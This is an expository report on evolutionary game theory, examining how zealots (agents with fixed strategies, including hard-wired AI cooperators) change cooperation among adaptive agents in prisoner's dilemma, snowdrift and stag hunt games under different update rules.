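# How zealots change cooperation among adaptive agents in evolutionary games

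## What a zealot is, and what counts as cooperation

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through a population whose members play games with one another and adjust what they do based on what they and others earn. A zealot is a member that always cooperates or always defects, whatever it earns. Zealots represent people or machines that do not respond to incentives. Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, give the example of people who try to get immunised regardless of the cost. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *The art of compensation*, consider AI products with hard-wired rules, whose makers avoid having them learn during use because it can be costly or dangerous.

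Suppose that 20 agents in a population of 100 always defect. The other 80 are adaptive agents, meaning that they change their behaviour by imitation, learning or reasoning. They may copy the defectors around them, or they may cooperate more than before, since in some games a defecting partner is a reason to cooperate. The outcome depends on the game and on the rule by which the 80 change their behaviour, and a careless count of cooperation can hide it.

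### Three games

When two agents meet, each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators earn R each (the reward), and two defectors earn P each (the punishment). When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff).

In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, though both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In a snowdrift game, also known as hawk-dove or chicken, a player does best by doing the opposite of the partner. A driver stuck behind a snowdrift would rather let the other driver shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the better choice only if enough others cooperate. Hunters need each other to bring down a stag, but each can catch a hare alone. The table gives one set of payoffs for each game,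 which *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) uses in some of its calculations.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Cooperator's average payoff minus defector's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Snowdrift | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 − c |
| Stag hunt | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | c − 0.5 |

The last column assumes random mixing, meaning every agent is equally likely to meet every other. The only feature of the population that then affects payoffs is c, the share of all agents, including zealots, that cooperate. A cooperator earns cR + (1 − c)S on average, and a defector earns cT + (1 − c)P. These averages need a slight correction in a small population because agents don't meet themselves. The difference between the two averages is the payoff gap, Δ.

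In both the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, Δ is zero when half the population cooperates. In the snowdrift game, players gain by cooperating when fewer than half do, so the population moves back towards one half. In the stag hunt, they gain by cooperating when more than half do, so the population moves away from one half, towards full cooperation or none.

### Update rules and selection strength

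Payoffs affect behaviour only through a rule that connects the two. Suppose that the 100 agents play the prisoner's dilemma and 40 of the 80 adaptive agents currently cooperate. Then c is 0.4, a cooperator earns 0.1 on average and a defector earns 0.6.

The Moran rule, which comes from population genetics, has agents copy in proportion to payoff. Pick an adaptive agent at random. Then pick a role model from the whole population, zealots included, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and let the agent take over the role model's strategy. Fitness here is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w, between 0 and 1, is the selection strength. If cooperators have fitness f and defectors have fitness g, the role model is a cooperator with probability

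cf / [cf + (1 − c)g].

At w = 0, payoffs have no effect and this probability equals the cooperators' share, 40%. It falls to 38.7% at w = 0.1 and 31.4% at w = 0.5. The rule requires positive fitness, so the selection strength w must stay below 1 when the sucker's payoff is −0.5. Cardillo and Masuda, who allow payoffs down to −1, keep w below 0.5.

The Fermi rule compares two agents directly. Pick an adaptive agent and a possible role model at random. The agent copies the role model with probability

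1 / (1 + exp[−β(role model's payoff − own payoff)]),

where β, zero or larger, is again the selection strength. In the example the payoffs differ by 0.5. At β = 1 a cooperator that compares itself with a defector switches with probability 0.62, and a defector that compares itself with a cooperator switches with probability 0.38. At β = 10 the two probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) spells out the extremes: at β = 0 copying is random, and as β grows without limit agents always copy the strategy with the higher payoff. Since β multiplies a payoff difference, doubling every payoff in the game has the same effect as doubling β, and a value of β means little without the payoffs that go with it.

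An agent can also respond to payoffs without copying anybody, by picking whichever action earns more against the current mix of behaviour. Such an agent always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the snowdrift game when c is below one half, and cooperates in the stag hunt when c is above one half. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (2026) calls these agents best responders and distinguishes them from imitators, who switch to the strategy of the highest earners. In a large, randomly mixing population where everyone has the same payoff table, the two usually make the same choice, except that an imitator cannot adopt a strategy that nobody is using. Their choices can differ when individuals have different payoffs. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that under both the Moran and the Fermi rule, a player may then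 copy a strategy that works well for its role model but lowers its own earnings.

Much of what zealots achieve depends on how often others copy them against their own interest, so it matters how strong selection is among people. In *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, Masuda (2012) gives an example in which T = 2 and the lowest payoff is 0. A selection strength of w = 0.1 then gives the best-paid player 11/9 the fitness of the worst-paid. He also cites an experiment by Traulsen and colleagues in which people playing a prisoner's dilemma failed to imitate the best earner about 30% of the time. This is evidence against very strong selection and, as Masuda notes, against excessively weak selection too.

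### What sets a zealot apart

*Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) defines zealots as a fraction z of agents that never change their strategy, a definition that fits most of the literature. Zealots still play the game, so they affect what others earn, and adaptive agents may imitate them. A zealous cooperator always cooperates, and a zealous defector always defects.

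A noisy agent changes its behaviour at random. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models from statistical physics, classes noise and zealotry together as forms of independence, because neither responds to others. But noise keeps both behaviours present in the population, while zealots of a single kind push it towards their own behaviour.

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's previous action. Its rule never changes, but its actions depend on what its partner does. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) has a language model play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a player that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random and one that plays tit-for-tat. Only the first two are zealots in the sense used here. Economists use a broader term, "commitment types", which can include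 a player committed to tit-for-tat.

An agent that starts out as a cooperator can later switch to defection, whereas a zealous cooperator never does. If agents copy each other at random, 20 ordinary cooperators among 80 defectors have a 20% chance of taking over the population; otherwise cooperation dies out. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) restate the general result in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, that a behaviour's chance of taking over equals its initial share. Adding a single zealous cooperator makes cooperation certain to take over eventually, because there is always a cooperator to copy and defection can never become permanent. Nakajima and Masuda note that this holds even in the prisoner's dilemma under the Moran rule, though the wait can grow exponentially with the size of the population, so in practice cooperation may never take over.

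Masuda also studies imperfect zealots, which cooperate with probability p when they update and otherwise copy like everyone else. He found that lowering p from 1 to 0.9 changed the outcome little, but the number of zealots mattered a good deal. Terrucha and colleagues' fixed agents are imperfect in a different way. They never learn, and they cooperate with a set probability in each interaction, so they count as zealots only when that probability is 0 or 1.

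An adversary that adapts its attack is even less like a zealot. It can look for weaknesses, choose its victims, and cooperate until defecting would do the most damage. Song and colleagues state that their committed agents have no superior reasoning, memory or targeting. A population that withstands zealous defectors may still fail to withstand an attacker that chooses when to defect.

### From opinions to games

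The idea of a zealot came from models of opinion, and the word's meaning has since shifted. *Opinion dynamics* traces the idea to work by Galam and Moscovici in 1991 and by Galam in 1997, which used the term "biased individuals". In 2003 Mobilia, in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, added a zealot to the voter model, in which each voter repeatedly adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. His zealot favoured one opinion. Its neighbours could convert it to the other, but it then returned to its favoured opinion at its own rate. On a line or a flat grid, this one zealot eventually converted an infinite population to its favoured opinion. In three dimensions, its influence weakened with distance.

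By 2007 Mobilia, Petersen and Redner were using "zealot" for a voter that never changes opinion, which is now the usual sense. Masuda cited this work and applied the idea to social dilemmas, where cooperators and defectors earn different amounts, unlike the voter model, where the two opinions are equally good. *Breaking co-existence* (Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) treats voter models and evolutionary games in a single framework. When all payoffs are equal, its evolutionary game becomes the voter model, apart from a change in the time scale.

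### Counting cooperation

With zealots present, "the level of cooperation" can mean at least three things. Total cooperation is the share c of all agents that cooperate. The adaptive cooperation rate x is the share of adaptive agents that cooperate, with zealots left out. If zealots make up a fraction z of the population, and zealous cooperators a share k of the population, then

c = (1 − z)x + k.

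When all the zealots defect, k is 0. Zealous defectors therefore lower total cooperation even if the adaptive agents don't react to them. For example, suppose 50 of 100 adaptive agents cooperate. If zealous defectors replace ten cooperators and ten defectors, total cooperation falls from 50% to 40%, although the remaining 80 adaptive agents behave as before.

The third measure is the mutual cooperation rate, the share of pairs of adaptive agents in which both cooperate. When pairs form at random, this rate is x squared, so it falls faster than x. If x drops from 80% to 40%, the rate drops from 64% to 16%.

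| Population of 100 | Adaptive cooperators | Total cooperation | x | Mutual cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No zealots | 50 of 100 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 zealous defectors, no reaction | 40 of 80 | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 zealous defectors, others make up for them | 50 of 80 | 50% | 62.5% | 39% |
| 20 zealous cooperators, no reaction | 40 of 80 | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 zealous cooperators, others take advantage | 30 of 80 | 50% | 37.5% | 14% |

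Total cooperation is 50% in three of these rows, but the adaptive agents behave differently in each. A study that reported only the total would find no effect in cases where zealots had changed the others' behaviour considerably. The total can also change when the adaptive agents' behaviour does not. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) defines the cooperation rate in its prisoner's dilemma as the proportion of cooperative actions across all agents and rounds, so a drop after extremist agents arrive combines any change in the others with the extremists' own defections. Song and colleagues, and Cardillo and Masuda, report the adaptive agents separately, and this report uses x as its main measure. Total cooperation is still important because it determines payoffs under random mixing.

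The number of zealots can also be expressed in two ways. The zealot fraction z is the number of zealots divided by the whole population, and the zealot density y is the number of zealots divided by the number of adaptive agents. In a population of 100 that includes 20 zealots, z = 0.2 and y = 20/80 = 0.25. The conversions are y = z/(1 − z) and z = y/(1 + y). The two values are close when zealots are few (z = 0.05 gives y = 0.053), but when half the population are zealots, z = 0.5 and y = 1.

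Papers do not always state whether they use a fraction or a density. Masuda's y is a density, and so is m in Nakajima and Masuda, although they describe it as a fraction of the population. Cardillo and Masuda use the same symbol for a fraction in their simulations and a density in their equations for infinite populations, so a value of 0.4 in the equations corresponds to z of about 0.29. In Kitching and colleagues, x needs converting because they divide the number of cooperating (or "+1") adaptive agents by the whole population. Dividing the result by 1 − z gives the rate among adaptive agents.

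### The imitation effect and the payoff effect

Zealots reach the adaptive agents by two routes. They are there to be copied, and the change this causes is the imitation effect. They also alter what cooperation and defection earn, and the change that comes from this is the payoff effect. For zealous cooperators under the Fermi rule, an equation from Cardillo and Masuda shows both at once. In the notation used here, x changes at the rate

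(1 − x) / [(1 + y)(1 + exp(βΔ))] × [(x + y) exp(βΔ) − x].

Zealots affect imitation by adding y to the term x + y, the cooperators available as role models. They affect payoffs through Δ, which depends on how many cooperators everyone meets.

Setting β to zero removes the effect of payoffs and leaves z(1 − x)/2. This is the pull of the voter model at half speed, because agents with equal payoffs copy only half the time under the Fermi rule. Mobilia and colleagues study this pull on its own, and it is always towards the zealots. In the voter model at full speed, with 20 zealous defectors among 100 voters, x halves about every three and a half rounds, where each agent gets one turn per round on average. When there are zealots on both sides, the adaptive agents end up with the same proportion of cooperators as the zealots. In a large population, 15 zealous cooperators and five zealous defectors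 lead to x = 75%.

The payoff effect, by contrast, can either raise or lower cooperation. Terrucha and colleagues isolate it by letting the fixed agents play while the adaptive agents copy only one another. Their game is a collective risk dilemma. Each member of a group of six can give up a tenth of its endowment, and if too few contribute, everyone loses everything with a probability of, for example, 90%. When the group needs three contributors and three fixed agents always contribute, the adaptive agents have no reason to. If the fixed agents never contribute, the adaptive agents have to reach the target by themselves, and they cooperate more. But when the group needs five contributors, fixed cooperators make the target easier to reach, which can raise the adaptive agents' cooperation.

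*Evolutionary games with facilitators* (Mobilia, 2013) adds a related kind of agent, the "cooperation facilitator", which nobody copies. A cooperator that meets a facilitator earns as much as it would from another cooperator, while a defector earns nothing. Facilitators therefore always shift payoffs in favour of cooperation, whereas zealous cooperators also benefit defectors, who earn T from meeting one.

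We can determine the payoff effect from Δ in the three games of this section. If half the adaptive agents again cooperate, c is 0.5 without zealots, 0.4 with 20 zealous defectors and 0.6 with 20 zealous cooperators.

| Payoff gap Δ | No zealots | 20 zealous defectors | 20 zealous cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Snowdrift | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Stag hunt | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

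The payoff effect reinforces the imitation effect in the stag hunt and opposes it in the snowdrift game. In the prisoner's dilemma the gap does not change, but only because, with the payoffs used here, defecting gains 0.5 against either kind of partner. In Masuda's version, where S and P are both zero, the gap is −(T − 1)c, so zealous cooperators make defection more tempting.

Agents that choose strictly by payoff do not copy others, so zealots can influence them only through payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, zealots of either kind would not change these agents' choices. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) describes a similar case in a model where agents hold opinions as well as choose actions. Fifteen well-connected agents committed to cooperation brought a whole network to cooperate, but only because they also spread their opinion. If they had only fixed their own actions,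 they would have had no effect, because the condition that determines the other agents' choices does not depend on what anyone else does.

When the two effects conflict, the outcome depends on the selection strength β. Suppose the 100 agents, including the 20 zealous defectors, play the snowdrift game, and 40 of the 80 adaptive agents cooperate. Cooperation now earns 0.1 more than defection, but an adaptive cooperator has 60 defectors it might copy, while an adaptive defector has only 40 cooperators. Under the Fermi rule, the payoff advantage multiplies the odds of copying a cooperator by exp(0.1β). This outweighs the smaller number of cooperators when exp(0.1β) exceeds 60/40, so cooperation among the 80 adaptive agents starts to rise if β is above about 4 and starts to fall if it is below.

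## Zealous cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma

Zealous cooperators cannot make cooperation more rewarding than defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can raise the level of cooperation if others copy them. Masuda's 2012 model shows how much copying alone can increase cooperation. He built it to explain experiments in which cooperation seemed to spread from person to person. In upstream reciprocity, for example, someone who has received help then helps a third person, which payoff maximisation alone does not explain. Conformity could also spread cooperation, but only if most people cooperate to begin with.

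### How copying can outweigh payoffs

The population in the model is infinite and mixes at random. Zealous cooperators have density y, and a share x of the adaptive agents cooperates. The payoffs are R = 1 and S = P = 0, with T above 1. Agents earn a payoff only when their partner cooperates, so a cooperator earns c on average and a defector earns Tc, where c = (x + y)/(1 + y) is total cooperation. Because S equals P, an agent who meets a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting, so the dilemma is mild while cooperation is rare.

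Adaptive agents follow the Moran rule. Cooperators have fitness f = 1 − w + wc, and defectors have fitness g = 1 − w + wTc. Defectors become cooperators at a rate proportional to (1 − x)(x + y)f, because they can copy both adaptive and zealous cooperators. Cooperators become defectors at a rate proportional to x(1 − x)g. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives

dx/dt ∝ (1 − x)[(x + y)f − xg].

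The missing factor, one over the average fitness, affects only the speed. Cooperation therefore rises as long as

(x + y)/x > g/f.

The left side is the number of cooperators available as role models for each adaptive cooperator. The right side is the defectors' copying advantage, meaning how many times more likely a given defector is than a given cooperator to serve as a role model. When x is close to zero, the left side is very large, so cooperation always increases from there. As x grows, the left side falls towards 1 + y. The expression in square brackets is a downward-curving parabola that starts above zero, so it crosses zero at most once. The population therefore ends up in the same state wherever it starts.

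For everyone to cooperate, the inequality must hold all the way to x = 1. There c is 1, f is 1 and g is 1 + w(T − 1). The condition 1 + y ≥ 1 + w(T − 1) rearranges to Masuda's result:

T ≤ 1 + y/w.

If T is larger, x settles where the two ratios are equal. At w = 1 the copying advantage is simply T, so x = y/(T − 1). For other values of w, the solution is

x = {−wy(T − 2) + √[w²y²(T − 2)² + 4w(T − 1)y(1 + y − w)]} / [2w(T − 1)].

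The table applies these formulas to y = 0.1, or about 9% of the whole population.

| Temptation T | Selection strength w | x at y = 0.1 | Zealot fraction z needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 100% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 73% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 2.5 | 0.1 | 80% | 13% |
| 2.5 | 1/3 | 38% | 33% |
| 2.5 | 1 | 7% | 60% |

Masuda plotted only w = 0.1 and w = 1, but expected much cooperation at w = 1/3 as well. The formula supports this expectation more strongly when the temptation to defect is small than when it is large.

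Weaker selection gives zealots more influence because defectors' higher payoffs do much less to offset the role models that zealots add. With 1,000 adaptive agents, 100 zealous cooperators, T = 2.5 and w = 1, each defector is 2.5 times as likely as each cooperator to serve as a role model. Switches to cooperation and to defection then balance at about 67 adaptive cooperators, because adding the 100 zealots gives 167 cooperators to copy, which is 2.5 times 67. At w = 0.1, the balance is at 800 adaptive cooperators. Defectors are then 12.5% fitter, and the zealots raise the number of cooperators to copy by the same 12.5%, from 800 to 900.

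Defection is still the better choice for every agent in this second case. Cooperators earn 0.82 on average and defectors earn 2.05, so 80% of the adaptive agents are acting against their own interest. They do so because they often copy others who earn less.

In a finite population, even one zealous cooperator eventually brings full cooperation, but the time this takes depends on T. Nakajima and Masuda showed that if T is below 1 + y/w, the time grows as N ln N, only slightly faster than the number N of adaptive agents. Above that value, it grows as √N exp(γN), where γ is a positive constant that shrinks as zealots become more common. At y = 0.2 and w = 1, the threshold is T = 1.2. They also found that the zealots' strategy takes over quickly in any game if selection is weak enough, which in this prisoner's dilemma means w below y/(T − 1).

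### Imperfect zealots

Few people always cooperate, so Masuda also tested this model with imperfect zealots, which cooperate unconditionally only with probability p. For each setting, he solved the equations numerically from 361 starting points, all of which led to the same end state. At w = 0.1, nearly everyone cooperated unless y and p were both small, even with T = 2.5. At w = 1 and T = 1.5, cooperation was around 40% over a wide range of y and p.

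He found that y matters more than p partly because he lowered p only from 1 to 0.9 but halved y from 0.1 to 0.05. Once the population has settled, a share p of the imperfect zealots are cooperating because their last choice was unconditional, and the rest behave like ordinary agents. Imperfect zealots of density y therefore have the same effect as perfect zealots of density py/[1 + (1 − p)y]. Lowering p from 1 to 0.9 at y = 0.1 is like removing 11% of the zealots. With T = 2.5 and w = 0.1, this lowers x from 80% to 75%, whereas halving y lowers it to 55%. At p = 0.5, an imperfect zealot would be equivalent to a little less than half a perfect one.

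### The same game under the Fermi rule

Masuda repeated his calculations with pairwise comparison (the Fermi rule of the previous section) at β = 0.5 instead of the Moran rule, and the results had the same general shape. But when Cardillo and Masuda simulated 10,000 agents eight years later under the Fermi rule at β = 10, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, zealots barely raised cooperation, even when they made up half the population.

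Their equation shows why. In this game defecting always earns 0.5 more, so under the Fermi rule the defectors' copying advantage is exp(β/2), and x settles at

x = y / [exp(β/2) − 1],

or at 1 if this expression exceeds 1. With y = 0.1, everyone cooperates at β = 0.1, 15% do at β = 1, and fewer than one in a thousand do at β = 10. Even when half the population are zealots, x is only 0.7% at β = 10. Cooperation among the adaptive agents rises in proportion to the zealots, with no sudden jump.

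The two papers are compatible because "strong selection" means different things in them. With the payoffs of the 2012 model, a defector's copying advantage under the Moran rule never exceeds T, even at w = 1, whereas under the Fermi rule it has no upper limit. At T = 1.5, the strongest selection in the 2012 paper gives an advantage of 1.5. In Cardillo and Masuda's game, the advantage is 1.65 at β = 1, which they call weak, and 148 at β = 10. When they applied the Moran rule to the same game, zealots produced full cooperation. By their equations, the necessary density of zealots is w/2, or about 0.245 at w = 0.49, the strongest selection they used. They list 0.5, which is the density for w = 1.

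Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, studied the Fermi rule with AI systems in the role of zealots. They call an AI that helps everyone unconditionally "Samaritan". Their general formula implies that Samaritans bring about full cooperation once their share of the population reaches

z = 1 − exp[−β(T − R)],

although the simplified version printed in the paper does not follow from it. If cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, then T − R is 1, and the required share is 10% at β = 0.1, 63% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5.

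Booker and colleagues compare Samaritans with "discriminatory" AI, which cooperates only with cooperators. Such a machine does whatever its human partner does, so copying it changes nothing, and it affects cooperation through payoffs. In a large population with the same costs and benefits, cooperation earns more than defection once discriminatory machines make up more than half of all agents, whatever the value of β. Favoring cooperation therefore takes fewer Samaritans than discriminatory machines when β is below about 0.7, and more when β is above that. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* reports the same reversal in calculations for 100 people. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) finds that unconditionally fair AI proposers in a bargaining game lose all effect under strong selection.

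The results throughout depend on the selection strength, β, multiplied by the gain from defecting. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, used a selection strength of 10, as in the discouraging simulations above, but the gain from defecting was at most 0.2. In a randomly mixing population of 500, large numbers of bots, nine in ten of which always cooperated, raised the other players' cooperation. The effect faded as the gain grew. With a gain of 0.1, it vanished when the selection strength rose beyond about 100. Si and colleagues also found that bots made the outcome more predictable under weak selection, where cooperation would otherwise thrive or die out largely by chance.

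### What the argument assumes

The claim that zealous cooperators promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends on four premises: that people copy one another, that they do so with little regard for payoffs, that they copy zealots as readily as anyone else, and that there is a source of zealots.

The argument depends on copying, but the experimental evidence that people copy is mixed. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) observed 144 players and found that those who could see their neighbours' earnings tended to copy the more successful ones, especially when the difference was large. They also list earlier experiments that found no imitation. Even their positive result is a problem for the argument, because the players copied those who earned more, and in a randomly mixing prisoner's dilemma defectors earn more.

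The outcome therefore depends on whether selection is weak enough. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues that Masuda relies on, allows an estimate. Its players failed to imitate the best earner 30% of the time. If this means that a person copies a better-paid role model with probability 0.7 and a worse-paid one with probability 0.3, the defectors' copying advantage is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. This is close to the case T = 2.5 and w = 1 in the table, and at y = 0.1 it gives x of about 7.5%, far from full cooperation. The conversion is rough because the players sat on a lattice and could compare several neighbours, and because the advantage would change with the stakes. Some of the 30% may also be experimentation, since the paper reports more spontaneous changes of strategy than many models assume. Experimentation sustains some cooperation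 without zealots, but it also sustains some defection, which makes full cooperation unlikely. The experiment doesn't establish that selection is as weak as w = 0.1.

The 2012 model gives zealots and ordinary agents the same influence over others. That assumption may fail when people can tell who the zealots are, as they often can with machines. Booker and colleagues allow for this by giving people one selection strength for copying humans and another for copying AI. The published version of their study, by Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024), *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner’s dilemma*, reports that cooperation is higher when people disregard how well the AI performs, because a Samaritan's low earnings then no longer discourage people from copying it. With a cost of cooperation of 1, zealots at y = 0.1 and β = 5 for copying humans, x is 0.07% if people give the machines'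 earnings the same weight. If they ignore those earnings and copy a machine half the time they compare themselves with one, x rises to 5%, which is still low.

People might also refuse to copy machines, in which case Samaritans would have no effect on x in this game. No experiment cited here directly measures whether people copy machines, and the closest evidence is about how they treat a machine partner. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, an experiment with 1,152 people, participants cooperated less with AI agents that had a cooperative persona than with human partners, but about as much with agents that had a fair persona as with humans.

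The last premise, that zealots are available, is open to an objection. In the 2012 model a defector earns T times as much as a zealot, so zealotry would die out if players could adopt or drop it according to its success. Masuda accepts that zealous cooperators will not emerge by evolution unless other games or dynamics are also at work, and he writes that he did not ask where they come from. He suggests that they may not care about material payoffs, or that they may value outcomes differently and so not face a dilemma where others do. His examples are military service, team sports and perhaps charity campaigns.

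This reply makes the assumption plausible for small numbers of people, which is all the model requires when selection is weak. But it leaves the evolution of cooperation partly unexplained, because the model starts with some cooperation that selection did not produce. AI systems avoid the problem of supply, since a developer can deploy as many fixed cooperators as it is willing to pay for. However, these may be the least influential zealots if people are reluctant to imitate machines.

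### Why zealous defectors change little

Without zealous cooperators, adaptive agents in this game end up defecting. In *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020), defectors take over a randomly mixing population completely, even though it begins with 95% cooperators and 5% defectors. Zealous defectors would speed this up by giving agents more defectors to copy. They can reduce cooperation in the long run only if something else, such as repeated encounters or a network, would otherwise sustain it.

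Zealous cooperators can sustain cooperation themselves, but zealous defectors easily disturb it. At T = 1.5, w = 0.1 and y = 0.1, all the adaptive agents cooperate. In the same equations, adding one zealous defector for every ten zealous cooperators lowers x, the share of adaptive agents that cooperate, to 86%, and adding equal numbers lowers it to 46%. Even one zealous defector makes full cooperation impossible, because a cooperator can always copy it. At T = 2.5, adding as many zealous defectors as zealous cooperators reduces x from 80% to 41%. Under weak selection, adaptive agents can imitate either kind of zealot, so the condition that lets a few zealous cooperators spread cooperation through a population also lets a few zealous defectors partly reverse it.

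## The snowdrift game, where the update rule decides the direction

Zealous cooperators can lower the others' cooperation in the snowdrift game, and zealous defectors can raise it. The opposite can also happen with the same zealots and payoffs if the adaptive agents use a different update rule. The payoffs in this section are R = 1, S = 0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0, so the payoff gap Δ is 0.5 − c.

### When agents follow payoffs exactly

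Suppose first that agents choose whichever action currently earns more, rather than copying others. Without zealots, half of them end up cooperating. *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics and Nature of Social Dilemmas* gives the general formula for this stable mix, S/(S + T − 1), which is 0.5 here. With zealots, the stable mix is still half of all agents cooperating, including the zealots.

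The adaptive agents therefore offset the zealots. If a fraction z of the population always cooperates, the adaptive agents supply only the rest of the required half:

(1 − z)x + z = 0.5, so x = (0.5 − z)/(1 − z).

If the zealots always defect, the adaptive agents have to supply all of it:

(1 − z)x = 0.5, so x = 0.5/(1 − z).

With 20 cooperating zealots in a population of 100, x is 0.375 and the mutual cooperation rate falls from 0.25 to 0.14. If the zealots defect instead, x is 0.625 and the rate rises from 0.25 to 0.39.

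Zealots of either kind leave the other agents' earnings unchanged. When half the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average, and a defector earns 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The zealots also earn 0.75, so unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, they are not at a disadvantage.

Adaptive agents can fully offset zealots only until the zealots make up half the population. If 60% of the population always cooperates, all the adaptive agents defect and earn 0.9 each. If 60% always defects, all the adaptive agents cooperate and earn 0.7 each. The limit depends on the payoffs. With S = 0.1, only one in six agents cooperates in the stable mix, so adaptive agents can offset zealous cooperators up to a sixth of the population, but zealous defectors up to five sixths.

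The argument also assumes that agents respond to current payoffs and don't all switch at once, since cooperation would then overshoot. *The Durability of Public Goods* describes a related problem in a population without zealots. If the good that cooperators produce lasts long enough, cooperation swings above and below one half before it settles, and for long periods nearly everyone may cooperate or nearly everyone may defect.

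### When agents copy in proportion to payoff

Under the Moran rule, zealots pull the other way. Masuda plotted results for this game without giving a formula, but one follows from his general equation. With zealous cooperators of density y, the population comes to rest when (x + y)f = xg, where f and g are the fitness of cooperators and defectors. At w = 1, fitness equals payoff, so f = (1 + c)/2 and g = 3c/2. Substituting c = (x + y)/(1 + y) and simplifying gives

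x = 0.5 + y,

up to full cooperation at y = 0.5, when a third of the population are zealots.

At y = 0.1, x is 0.60 under the Moran rule, whereas agents that follow payoffs exactly would settle at 0.45. In a population with 1,000 adaptive agents, adding 100 zealous cooperators therefore raises the number of adaptive cooperators from 500 to 600 under the Moran rule, but would lower it from 500 to 450 if agents followed payoffs exactly.

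For zealous defectors, the same equation leads to the condition

2x² − (3 + 4y)x + 1 + y = 0.

At y = 0.1 its relevant solution is about 0.43, compared with 0.55 for agents that follow payoffs exactly.

Copying makes adaptive agents better off among zealous cooperators and worse off among zealous defectors. In these two examples, they earn an average of 0.87 and 0.64 respectively, compared with 0.75 when they follow payoffs exactly. Always taking the better-paid action therefore protects the population from zealous defectors, but also prevents it from benefiting from zealous cooperators.

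Weaker selection strengthens the influence of both kinds of zealot. Nakajima and Masuda derived the condition under which zealous cooperators quickly bring a finite population to full cooperation, which is w < 2y with these payoffs. At w = 0.1, a density just above 0.05, about 5% of the population, is enough. The condition is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5 because only the difference between T and R matters once nearly everyone cooperates. When w is above 2y, full cooperation takes so long to reach that a large population in practice stays near its stable mix.

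Zealous defectors are about as powerful at w = 0.1. By Masuda's equation, cooperation disappears among the adaptive agents once the density of zealous defectors reaches w/[2(1 − w)], or 0.056. But at w = 1, no number of zealous defectors can push x below a quarter, because defectors surrounded by defectors earn next to nothing, and under the strongest selection hardly anyone copies them.

Masuda plots results for both perfect and imperfect zealous cooperators. He reports that x is well above 0.5 over a wide range of densities, particularly at w = 0.1. Here too, imperfection lowers x only a little. At w = 1 and y = 0.2, perfect zealots raise x to 70%, and zealots that cooperate unconditionally only half the time raise it to 59%.

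### The selection strength at which the direction changes

Cardillo and Masuda found that zealous cooperators can either raise or lower x under a single rule, the Fermi rule. In their simulations at β = 10, x fell gradually as the share of zealots grew from zero to half the population, because defectors exploited the zealots. Their equation for an infinite population gives an x of 43% when a fifth of the population are zealots and 30% when half are. If agents followed payoffs exactly, these values would be 37.5% and zero, so agents still sometimes copy against their self-interest at β = 10. The fall is steeper at β = 100. At β = 1, x instead rises to 74% when a fifth of the population are zealots, and everybody cooperates once zealots make up 39%.

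In the earlier example of 20 zealous defectors among 100 agents, the imitation effect and the payoff effect balanced at a β of about 4. They can also balance when the zealots are cooperators. If 100 zealous cooperators join 1,000 adaptive agents, half of whom cooperate, there are 600 cooperators to copy and only 500 defectors, but defecting now earns 0.045 more than cooperating. The two effects cancel at β = 4.0, so x rises when β is lower and falls when it is higher.

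The turning point hardly depends on the number of zealots, and is still only 4.4 when they are half the population. For small numbers of zealots, the equation also shows how many adaptive cooperators each zealous cooperator adds:

2/β − 1/2.

The first term comes from imitation and shrinks as selection strengthens. The second is the offsetting described above, which is the same at any β. A zealous defector has the mirror-image effect. The table compares the rules at y = 0.1, when zealots are 9% of the population. The values in the first row follow from the offsetting formulas, and the rest are solutions of the equations published by Masuda and by Cardillo and Masuda.

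| How adaptive agents choose | x with zealous cooperators | x with zealous defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Follow payoffs exactly | 45% | 55% |
| Fermi rule, β = 10 | 47% | 53% |
| Fermi rule, β = 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Fermi rule, β = 1 | 62% | 38% |
| Moran rule, w = 1 | 60% | 43% |
| Moran rule, w = 0.1 | 100% | 0% |

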